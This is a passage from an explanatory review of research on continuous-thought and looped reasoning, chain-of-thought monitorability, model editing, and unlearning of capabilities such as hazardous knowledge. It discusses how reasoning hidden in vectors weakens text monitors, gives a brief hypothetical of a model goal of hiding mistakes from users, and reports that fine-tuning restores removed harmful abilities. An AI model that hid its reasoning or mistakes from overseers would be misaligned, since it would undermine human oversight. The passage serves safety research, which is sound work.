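2. The model runs through all its layers and produces a final vector. An ordinary model would convert this vector into probabilities and choose a token.
3. The continuous-thought model skips that conversion and uses the vector itself as the input at the next position.
4. After several such vectors, another marker ends the stretch, and the model writes its answer in ordinary text.

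If h_t is the final vector at step t, the next input is e_{t+1} = g(h_t), where g either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation. Coconut's training replaces written steps with vectors in stages, while a related method, CODI, trains a model to compress written reasoning into vectors (*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, 2026).

A vector can carry more information than a word. Suppose a model working through a maze gives "left" a probability of 55% and "right" 45%. If it writes "left", the early layers start the next step from that word, whereas a vector could keep both possibilities open. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) cites a theoretical result that continuous thoughts can represent several branches of a search at once. But its own measurements, on a model with repeated layers, fit a single line of computation better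 than a parallel search.

Looped transformers run a block of layers several times before producing the next token. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes one with about 200 million parameters. When each layer could repeat up to three times, the model scored 22% higher on mathematics than the same design without loops, but barely improved on everyday knowledge. Mathematics seems to benefit from more serial computation, while everyday knowledge depends more on what the model has stored.

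Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in each vector, S is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 8,192 entries and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning doesn't increase the depth, because the count restarts at each token. Using 1,000 continuous thoughts would raise it to about 5.2 million. Running all 60 layers twice before each token would double it to 10,320.

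These figures depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material people can understand, even if later training makes the text hard to follow. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that revises many tokens together over repeated rounds. The model's estimated depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the states between rounds are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. A tool like the one used to read the J-space might make some continuous thoughts readable, but researchers would have to test it on models that reason with them.

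*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) reports that looped designs, which had already solved Sudoku and maze problems in small models, had begun to scale to general-purpose language models. By late 2026, these designs had not replaced written reasoning. Among openly available models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and depth had grown slowly in recent years.

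Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that OpenAI had used looping in part of Astra. OpenAI researchers, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also said that OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. They consider the extra depth a possible reason for Astra's lower monitorability, but the cause is unclear. A looped model can still write out its reasoning, though it may need to write less of it.

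### Which observation would decide between the arguments?

For easy questions, both arguments are consistent with the text merely reporting the model's reasoning, so results like those on MMLU-Redux can't show which argument is right. Their predictions differ for problems with many dependent steps. If the separation argument holds for such problems, the reasoning components will reach the answer by themselves, and the model will do about as well without writing out the steps. If the depth argument is right, accuracy without written steps will drop sharply beyond a certain number of steps, even in a model with cleanly separate language and reasoning components.

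Researchers could test whether models rely on their written steps by using problems that need 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dependent steps. Each model would solve them with its own written steps, with no written steps, and with meaningless filler of the same length as its written steps. The filler gives the model more positions to compute over, but it can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. Researchers could also change one intermediate value in the written steps and see whether the answer changes to match. This second test wouldn't be enough alone, because a model might follow the altered text even though it had already found the right answer internally.

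Researchers would need to compare models of equal depth and ability whose language and reasoning components overlap to different degrees to find out whether separation itself weakens text monitoring. If a monitor predicts behaviour on long problems equally well for all the models, separation isn't weakening it, but if it does worse on the more divided models, separation is a problem even where the model has to write out its reasoning. Boppana and colleagues' results for R1 favour the depth argument, but they didn't control the number of dependent steps or measure separation.

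Developers need part of this evidence anyway. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for ways to measure which dangerous capabilities models have without their chain of thought. Developers would have to repeat these measurements for each new model, since it may not need written reasoning for tasks that required it in an earlier model.

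## Editing one component without disturbing the other

A developer who finds that a model holds a false belief or repeats a reasoning error will want to correct it without changing anything else. If language and reasoning had separate components, the developer could try to find the components responsible for the error and edit those. This plan assumes that the best place to change something is where the model stores it, an assumption that mostly failed when researchers tested it for facts.

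### Three kinds of edit

A developer can change a few weights to alter a fact the model has learned, add or remove a direction in the activations while the model runs, or fine-tune some components and freeze the rest.

| Edit | What the developer supplies | What changes | What to check for off-target effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | A prompt and a new answer, such as "Paris is located in" and "Italy" | One matrix in one MLP, permanently | Answers about similar subjects, such as Marseille |
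| Direction edit | Sets of example inputs, such as the same problems in several languages | Activations at chosen layers, only while the edit is switched on | Accuracy on other tasks, and the language of the answer |
| Partial fine-tuning | Training examples and a list of components | All the weights in the listed components | Accuracy on tasks outside the training set |

(In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer could also change which experts the router picks.)

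The best-known weight edit is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. An MLP's last step multiplies the activations of its neurons, x, by a matrix W. ROME replaces W with a matrix W′ for which

W′x = Wx + (b · x)a

The developer chooses the vector b so that b · x is large when the model has just read "Paris", and the vector a so that adding it makes "Italy" the likely answer. But the same matrix processes all other text, so the edit affects any input for which b · x isn't zero. If b · x is 1 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "Marseille", "Marseille" gets a tenth of the push towards "Italy".

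Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, measured this leakage with a neighborhood score. If p and p* are the probabilities of "Italy" as the answer for Marseille before and after the edit, the score is

N = 1 − |p* − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

The denominator is the largest possible change, so the score runs from 0, for the largest change, to 1, for no change. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.26, N is 1 − 0.24/0.98, or about 0.76. The researchers also scored how far each edit moved the new answer's probability towards 1 (the rewrite score) and whether the change held when they paraphrased the prompt.

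An edit could get a perfect neighborhood score and still damage the model's arithmetic or grammar, because the score covers only closely related facts.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase and colleagues located facts with causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.1%. They then restore the original activations around one layer and measure how much the probability recovers. If it rises to 47%, restoring that layer has recovered about half of what the noise removed. If restoring a layer recovers much of the probability, that layer carries much of the information about the fact.

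They did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. If tracing showed where to edit, edits at a given layer would work best on the facts that tracing located there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and rewrite scores, which measure an edit's success, was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

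These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other scores, another model and another dataset. When they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

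The researchers explain that information builds up in the residual stream from layer to layer. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 3 units of evidence for France. An edit at layer 6 that adds 5 units for Italy can outweigh them, even though layer 6 contributed nothing to the original answer. In the researchers' words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, which suggests that it should matter where information enters. They also point out that tracing shows which activations carry a fact, whereas an editor needs to know which weights can change the answer.

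Later work suggests that causal tracing is not always a reliable guide to which layer to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. This is a single fact, but it shows how hard it can be to choose one layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in blanked-out tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers that tracing identified were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because editing worked well across a much wider range of layers than tracing identified.

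Locating individual neurons may be more useful than locating layers. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that a neuron-level method changed facts more successfully than methods based on causal tracing, and affected unrelated facts less. It also made the model somewhat less fluent, a side effect that a clean split between language and knowledge should prevent.

All of this evidence concerns facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research focuses on facts because they are convenient, with a clear subject and a clear target answer, and that the patterns may not extend to other kinds of learning. A habit of faulty inference has no clear subject or target answer. The closest evidence on reasoning comes from Han and colleagues, whose estimates of which neurons mattered predicted which abilities would suffer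 when they ablated those neurons. But a developer could know which neurons to ablate to impair an ability and still not know how to correct it.

### Removing the language from an activation

A direction can run across all of a model's neurons, so editing one doesn't depend on finding the right neurons. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) used such an edit in *When Less Language is More* to test whether a model reasons better when its activations carry less information about which language it is reading.

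They took 7,500 mathematics problems, machine-translated into ten languages, and recorded the model's activation at the last token of each problem. They then averaged these activations for each language at each layer. They split each average, m_l, into a part that all the languages share and a part that depends on the language:

m_l ≈ m_a + M_s γ_l

The vector m_a is the shared part. The columns of M_s are a small set of directions along which the languages differ, and γ_l gives the amount of each direction in language l. The directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another and to m_a. To remove the language from an activation h, the researchers subtract the part of it that lies along these directions:

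ĥ = h − λ M_s M_sᵀ h

The number λ sets the strength of the edit, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal).

Suppose activations have two entries and average (0.8, −0.6) for English and (2, 1) for Thai. The difference, (1.2, 1.6), has length 2, so the language direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). A Thai activation of (2, 1) contains 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units of u. Removing all of it gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which is the English average. Removing only a fraction λ = 0.4 of it gives (1.52, 0.36), which keeps 60% of the Thai component. The English average contains no u, so the edit doesn't change it.

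In Qwen2.5-7B, activations for other languages similarly moved towards those for English after the edit, while the English ones hardly moved. Even the Chinese activations did, although Qwen's developers trained the model heavily on Chinese.

### What happened to reasoning and to the output language

In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues removed up to 40% of the language component in the middle layers and strengthened it by up to 40% in the higher layers, so that the model would still answer in the right language. They tested ten models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The table shows results for four of the models. "Same language" is the share of responses in the language of the question.

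| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Same language before | Same language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.8% | 70.8% | 79.8% | 84.4% |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 44.7% | 48.2% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% | 85.4% | 27.2% | 27.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3% | 84.6% | 56.4% | 60.5% |

Average accuracy rose in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Accuracy on a commonsense test and a general knowledge test also rose in all ten, by about 3 points on average.

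This consistency is weaker evidence for the edit than it seems. The researchers searched for the strengths that gave the best results, over a range that included zero, or no edit. If they searched using the same questions they used for the results, the edit could hardly have scored worse than no edit. The smallest gains are also no larger than the variation between runs, since the unedited Qwen2.5-3B averages 56.4% in one of the paper's tables and 55.8% in another. The paper emphasizes large relative gains in Swahili, but no model gained more than 3.2 percentage points on the mathematics problems in that language. The one model whose Swahili score doubled went from 8 correct answers out of 250 to 16.

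In a separate experiment on three models, accuracy generally rose as the researchers removed more of the language component and fell as they added more, most steeply in QwQ-32B. This is better evidence because a search for the best setting wouldn't produce that pattern. A comparison with removing the same number of random directions would still help.

With strong edits, QwQ-32B's accuracy on Thai problems rose by more than 10 points, but the share of its responses in Thai fell from about 90% to below 40%. Bengali and Swahili showed a similar trade-off, whereas English and Chinese responses stayed almost entirely in the right language. Removing the language component from the lower and middle layers left the output language fairly stable, while removing it from the top layers sharply reduced the share of responses in the right language.

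I think Zhao and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that language and reasoning are separable. The directions they removed encode *which* language the model is using, not language in general, and the edited model still has to parse its prompt and write grammatical sentences. Because the activations moved towards English, the gains may come from making the model process a Thai problem more like an English one, since it was trained on far more English problems.

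Zhao and colleagues also compared their edit with further training, using Qwen2.5-3B. The edit raised average accuracy from 55.8% to 59.0%, close to the 60.3% from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on translated solutions lowered accuracy to 49.1%, but this figure is doubtful because the 11 language scores behind it are all multiples of 10, which is unlikely with 250 problems in each language.

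### Would an edit made in English hold in Thai?

The movement towards English suggests that models represent some of the same content similarly across languages. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with opposites also supports this, because swapping English words inside the model changed its answer in Chinese. If a model uses one representation of Paris in all its languages, a developer might need to correct a fact about Paris only once.

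But sharing a concept doesn't guarantee that an edit will transfer. In the formula for ROME, the size of the edit's effect is proportional to b · x. Suppose b · x is 1 when the model reads "Paris" in English and 0.3 when it reads the name in Thai script. The Thai prompt then gets only 30% of the correction, which may not be enough to change the answer. This could easily happen if the edit comes at an early layer, before the model has converted the two spellings into a common representation. The model may also keep giving the old answer in Thai if the vector a pushes towards the English word "Italy" rather than the concept.

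A developer could check whether an edit works across languages by making it in English and then calculating the rewrite and neighborhood scores separately in each language. If an edit corrects a dangerous belief only in English, users could easily get around it by asking in another language.

### A shared core and language-specific weights

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, looked for the weights that several languages share. They used six models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned each model separately on literary works in English, Chinese and French, and scored the importance of each weight θ for each language L:

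I_L(θ) = |θ| × Σ_t |∂Loss_L/∂θ|

The sum runs over the training steps. A weight scores highly if it is large and the model's error is sensitive to it. The researchers added up the three scores for each weight and called the top 1% the core.

To find weights specific to one language, they converted the scores to percentile ranks and subtracted the higher of the other two languages' ranks. A weight ranked at 0.99 for Chinese, 0.60 for English and 0.70 for French gets 0.29 for Chinese. A weight ranked at 0.99 for all three gets zero. They again took the top 1% for each language.

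Setting the core weights to zero destroyed the models' ability to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. This is worse than guessing at random, which would give a perplexity equal to the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Zeroing the weights specific to one language did more selective damage and left most of the model's abilities in place.

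Cui and colleagues also used the models to predict brain activity in 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. Removing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60%. Removing one language's weights had smaller effects, mostly on predictions for native speakers of that language. The English and French weights also affected predictions for each other's speakers more than for Chinese speakers. Editing a model's French might therefore affect its English more than its Chinese.

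The core contains whatever the model needs to predict text in all three languages, which could include reasoning, grammar or basic machinery that keeps activations in a normal range, so it isn't necessarily a store of shared concepts. The importance score also favours large weights, so comparing the core with randomly chosen weights has the same weakness as it does for outlier units. The researchers acknowledge that the loss of brain prediction could partly reflect general damage.

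A change to the core would probably reach every language, but it could also break the model. Language-specific weights look safer to edit, though Wu and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and English neurons showed that the method used strongly affects which neurons are identified as language-specific.

### Fine-tuning only the components that match a skill

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) tested whether it helps to train only the parts of a model associated with a skill. The tests used LLaMA 2 and two models derived from it, LLaMA 2-Chat and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters.

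The researchers began with 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and a list of 53 cognitive skills, such as working memory, planning and empathy. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to label the skills each question required. They then pruned the models separately for each set of questions, removing the weights that mattered least for answering them. They call each whole weight matrix a module, such as one of the matrices in a layer's MLP. A matrix counted as important for a set of questions if it kept most of its weights and the pruned model's accuracy changed little. The researchers combined these results with the skill labels to link skills to matrices and group the matrices into communities with similar skills.

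The communities had distinct mixtures of skills. But when the researchers clustered skills by the matrices they relied on, the clusters matched psychologists' standard categories, such as memory and social cognition, only about as well as chance, with adjusted Rand indices between about −0.05 and 0.08.

Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on questions that matched a community's skills. They trained only that community's matrices, the same number of randomly chosen matrices, or all the matrices. Training all of them gave the highest accuracy. Training the matching community did no better than training random matrices, although it changed the weights more. They conclude that developers should let learning spread through the whole model instead of confining it to selected modules.

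Their comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from more precise selection. A weight matrix serves thousands of neurons, so the division that Han and colleagues found among the top 0.1% of neurons could exist inside every matrix without showing up in a comparison of whole matrices. The random matrices were also very similar to the ones they replaced, since each was the same type of matrix from one or two layers away. With validation sets of 100 questions and accuracy around 50%, the sampling error was about 5 points, enough to hide a modest advantage.

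More importantly for editing, Bhandari and colleagues didn't report what happened to skills they weren't training. A developer might accept a slightly smaller improvement in arithmetic if it left the model's grammar untouched. Their results show that training everything improves the target skill most, but not whether it also does more damage to other skills.

### Which edits a split would help with

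A split between language and reasoning would help most with changes to form. If a model keeps making the same grammatical agreement error, a developer could adjust the components that handle agreement and expect little harm to its arithmetic, since ablating language neurons hardly affected reasoning in Han and colleagues' study. Style changes that affect only word choice or sentence length should also do little harm to reasoning, although a style such as "explain every step" changes how the model reasons. A developer could also change the output language, provided the edit is in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues' results with Thai show that the choice of language can change a great deal while the model still solves the problem.

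The split would help much less with correcting a factual error. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe to take together. The error affects both its direct answers and the inferences it makes when planning a patient's treatment. An edit that changes only the direct answer could leave the model recommending the combination in a treatment plan. The developer needs to change a representation that both uses depend on, or correct each use separately. Either way, the tests have to cover paraphrases, other languages, and portability, which is editing researchers' term for whether the model can reason from the corrected fact.

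A goal is even harder to edit, because it isn't tied to a single prompt and answer. A goal of hiding mistakes from users, for example, would affect which facts a model looks for, which plan it chooses and how it words its report. If a developer suppressed the goal only in the language components, the reports might sound more candid while the plans stayed the same. The most promising result so far is Gurnee and colleagues' training on honest reflections. It didn't depend on separating language from reasoning, and it seems to have worked at least partly through word-like representations that serve both.

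## Removing a capability after training

A developer who removes a capability wants it to stay removed even if somebody trains the model further. Most capabilities that people want to remove are narrower than a reasoning module. Helping to design a weapon, for example, combines specialist knowledge with the reasoning and language that a model also uses to help with homework. Deleting the model's general reasoning would probably stop it from helping with the weapon, but it would also stop it from helping with homework.

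*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified a tiny set of weights that models need to produce harmful responses. But keeping only those weights and zeroing the rest made a model collapse, so the complete mechanism has to include general language components that harmless tasks also use.

General abilities are hard to remove cleanly. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes attempts to remove 24 abilities, one at a time, from a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The attempt to remove "language generation" only lowered accuracy on that task from 100% to 77.8%, but raised the model's overall perplexity from 11.12 to 50.60.

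### Removing chemistry and keeping algebra

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget chemistry and keep algebra. To work out how much water forms when 44 grams of propane burn, the model has to balance the reaction

C₃H₈ + z O₂ → x CO₂ + y H₂O

Counting carbon atoms gives x = 3, counting hydrogen gives 2y = 8, and counting oxygen gives 2z = 2x + y. So y is 4 and z is 5. A propane molecule weighs 44 atomic units and four water molecules weigh 72, so the answer is 72 grams.

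| What the model needs | What else needs it |
|---|---|
| The formula of propane and the weights of the atoms | Little outside chemistry |
| The rule that a reaction conserves atoms | Chemistry and some physics |
| Solving 2y = 8 and 2z = 2x + y | All of algebra |
| Reading the question and writing the answer | Every task |

If the developer removes the ability to solve equations, the model fails the propane question and every other question with an unknown. Removing the formula and the atomic weights does much less harm to the model's other abilities, but a user could type those facts into the prompt, and the model would solve the problem as before.

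Some questions are hard to classify. For example, chemistry and algebra textbooks both include problems about how much water will dilute a 20% salt solution to 5%. Before testing any method of removal, the developer has to decide whether the model should still be able to answer such questions.

### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced a simple method called selective pruning. It needs a forget set, which is text that exemplifies the unwanted ability, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. The procedure has four steps:

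1. Run the model on both sets and record the average size of each MLP neuron's activation on each.
2. Give each neuron n the score I_forget(n) / (I_retain(n) + ε), where I is the average from step 1 and ε is a small constant.
3. Delete the neurons with the highest scores by setting the weights into and out of them to zero.
4. Measure the model's performance on both sets, then recalculate the scores and repeat.

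In the chemistry example, with ε = 0.01, a neuron that averages 0.8 on chemistry and 0.1 on algebra would score 0.8/0.11, or about 7.3. A neuron that averages 0.9 on both would score about 1, so it would be deleted much later. A nearly inactive neuron that averages 0.04 on chemistry and 0.004 on algebra would score about 2.9. Without ε, it would score 10 and be deleted first, although deleting it would probably achieve nothing.

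The score depends on how active a neuron is, not on how much it affects the answer. Wu and colleagues' experiments with Chinese and English neurons showed how much the two can differ. Deleting neurons is also a form of zero ablation, which Pochinkov and Schoots defend by noting that zero is the usual value for most of the neurons they prune.

They used computer code as the forget set and general text, with most of the code filtered out, as the retain set. In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning that cut accuracy on code by about 35% also cut accuracy on general text by 5%. When pruning cut accuracy on code by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Accuracy here means how often the model's top guess for the next token is right, so these figures don't directly show whether the model could still write a working program.

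Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Abilities were also harder to separate in the Pythia models, the only language models in the study trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each ability over more neurons. They now suggest that it makes neurons more specialized, though the models differ in other ways too.

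### A later test on mathematics and code

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried selective pruning on four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The pruning removed the models' ability to do grade-school mathematics and kept their ability to program in Python. But when they tried to remove programming and keep mathematics, the models wrote nonsense with only 0.01% of their neurons pruned.

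Li and colleagues think the likely reason is that the two skills share neurons. But that doesn't explain why removal failed in only one direction, since the shared neurons are the same in both. Perhaps the ranking for code picked out a few neurons that the model needs for all text, like the outlier units that may have distorted the localizer experiments. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work that found individual weights whose removal can wreck a model.

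Li and colleagues' best method blocks questions that call on the targeted skill. It records the region of activation space that one type of question, such as mathematics, usually occupies. When a new question falls in that region, the system stops the model and returns "Your query is not valid." For most of the skills they tested, performance fell by more than 80% on the target and by less than 10% on other skills. This could work well for a company that runs the model on its own servers. But the ability is still in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model could recover it by leaving out the check.

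### Separating memorization from reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ranked directions in a model's weights by curvature, without using a forget set. A direction has high curvature if the model's loss rises sharply when the weights move slightly along it.

A passage that a model has memorized word for word depends on very exact weights, so the loss on that passage is highly curved in some directions in weight space. But different passages depend on different directions, so the directions used for recitation tend to have low average curvature over a large body of text, while those that many passages share have higher averages. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average of only 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage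 has an average of 1.

Calculating the curvature exactly isn't practical for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix W, they recorded the activations a going in and the gradients g at its output over about 20 million tokens, and computed two averages:

A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]

The average A has perpendicular directions vⱼ, its eigenvectors, with strengths μⱼ. Likewise, G has eigenvectors uᵢ with strengths λᵢ. Each pair of directions uᵢ and vⱼ defines one component of W, with size uᵢᵀWvⱼ and approximate curvature λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until they had 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

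For example, if the strengths are 4 and 1 for G and 3 and 1 for A, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, totaling 20. The first component alone accounts for 60% of the total, so the edit removes the other three.

Merullo and colleagues made this edit to two matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. The share of memorized training passages that the model completed exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For well-known quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to tune the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

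The table shows how much of its original score the edited model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

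These results are a strong reason not to treat "reasoning" as a single removable capability, so a developer who wanted to remove it would first have to specify which kind. Han and colleagues put logic and arithmetic in one domain, formal reasoning, yet after this edit the model lost about 30% of its mathematics score and almost none of its logic score.

However, Merullo and colleagues didn't report an edit that damaged logic and spared arithmetic, so arithmetic may simply be more fragile. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, but a model can evaluate a logical expression correctly by luck because the answer is either true or false. This happened in an example that the paper presents as improved reasoning. The edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as False, but along the way it wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as True.

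Facts that appear often in text mostly survived the edit, while accuracy on the rarest kind, such as the name of a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. Hazardous knowledge is often rare too, so an edit like this might weaken it, but it would also weaken rare facts about history or medicine. The edited model could still use a fact given in the prompt, such as the formula of propane.

### When other components make up for the loss

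Researchers usually check a removal by measuring how far the model's score falls, but this can be misleading because other components may compensate for the one removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when language models recalled facts after an ablation, other components made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads in several models, although the compensation was imperfect and varied from head to head.

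It might seem that a backup switches on when the first component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were active all along and were pushing the other way. They studied four models judging whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the strength of the core's signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and found that the contribution of a typical later component followed a straight line:

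E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning that it responds in the direction opposite to the signal.

Suppose the core adds 5 to the model's lead for the right answer, and a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model, the counterweight contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so the total lead is 3. Removing the core's signal takes away 5 but raises the counterweight's contribution to 1, so the lead becomes 1. The lead falls by only 2, although the core was contributing 5.

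Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The researchers had picked components that make words about truth or falsity more or less likely, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

A counterweight can make a component look less important than it was even if it doesn't contain a second copy of the ability, but a second copy is a more serious problem for removal. If two circuits can each do a task alone, switching off just one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculate their scores after each round of pruning partly because a backup may take over. This can expose a copy that becomes active on the forget set, but not one that becomes active only on other prompts.

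The score can also fall too far if the model's output becomes incoherent. When Orgad and colleagues kept their pruned models from refusing harmful requests, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer. Incoherent output doesn't show whether a model has lost the ability, which was also the problem with the language lesions that reduced models to gibberish.

### The retraining test

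Further training helps to show whether an ability has been removed or the model just can't express it. The developer trains the treated model on a small amount of material about the removed subject, counts the steps it needs to reach a certain score, and repeats the test on a comparison model that never learned the subject. If the treated model needs 50 steps and the comparison model needs 1,000, the treatment left most of the ability hidden in the weights.

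The comparison model should differ from the treated model only in never having learned the target capability. A model that knows algebra will probably learn to balance chemical equations quickly, even if it has never seen one. If the treated model knew algebra and the comparison model didn't, the treated model's recovery would look suspiciously fast. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses comparison models whose training data never included the target, in experiments with Korean and English text and with arithmetic. Training such a model from scratch is much more expensive at the scale of a commercial system. Pochinkov and Schoots didn't run a retraining test because of the cost, so their results can't show whether pruning removed the ability to write code or only hid it.

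Researchers can also test removal with fewer resources by training the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others. If retraining on facts about propane restores the model's ability to give the boiling point of ethanol, which was not in the retraining data, the model had probably kept that fact. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a score for a model's resistance to relearning, but its tests involve image classifiers.

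If a model passes a retraining test, that shows only that the capability did not return under the kinds of retraining the developer tried. Someone with more data, more time or a different method might still recover it.

### How unlearning methods have fared

The results for pruning are discouraging because fine-tuning can reverse much of its effect. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) deleted neurons from models specialized in mathematics or code. Fine-tuning restored much of the lost performance, especially in the most heavily pruned models. Orgad and colleagues also found that fine-tuning pruned models on harmful examples largely restored harmful responses, although some retrained models imitated the structure of a harmful answer without useful content. They conclude that pruning had disrupted how the models produced these responses but left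 much of the underlying knowledge in place.

Most unlearning methods adjust the weights through further training instead of deleting neurons. A common approach is to train the model to assign the unwanted text a lower probability. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as a side effect, this disrupts the model's prediction of the words that follow and makes its writing less coherent.

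Many of these methods also do badly when someone retrains the model. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and other changes to the weights often restored unlearned models to nearly their original accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Training on only one of these subjects also recovered knowledge of the other, so the models had evidently kept much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove.

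Unlearning held up better in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), where unlearned models stayed well below their original accuracy on the same two subjects after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. The choice of retraining text evidently makes a large difference, and its subject may not be the only thing that matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes unlearning failures under harmless retraining to syntax. If that is right, developers should also test retraining text that resembles the removed material only in sentence structure.

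Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested one possible reason why unlearning is fragile in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025). Training a finished model further may add shallow circuits that suppress certain responses in certain contexts, without changing the underlying mechanisms. Their method builds separate suppressing mechanisms for different parts of the unwanted data, so that retraining on one part is less likely to undo the rest. It made several unlearning methods more resistant to relearning, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

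Some newer papers report much better results. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model's accuracy on the removed facts was 3% after further fine-tuning, compared with 23% for the closest competing method. When the researchers retrained the model on two of five removed topics, accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a stage to existing methods and reports less recovery in a three-billion-parameter model after both targeted and harmless retraining.

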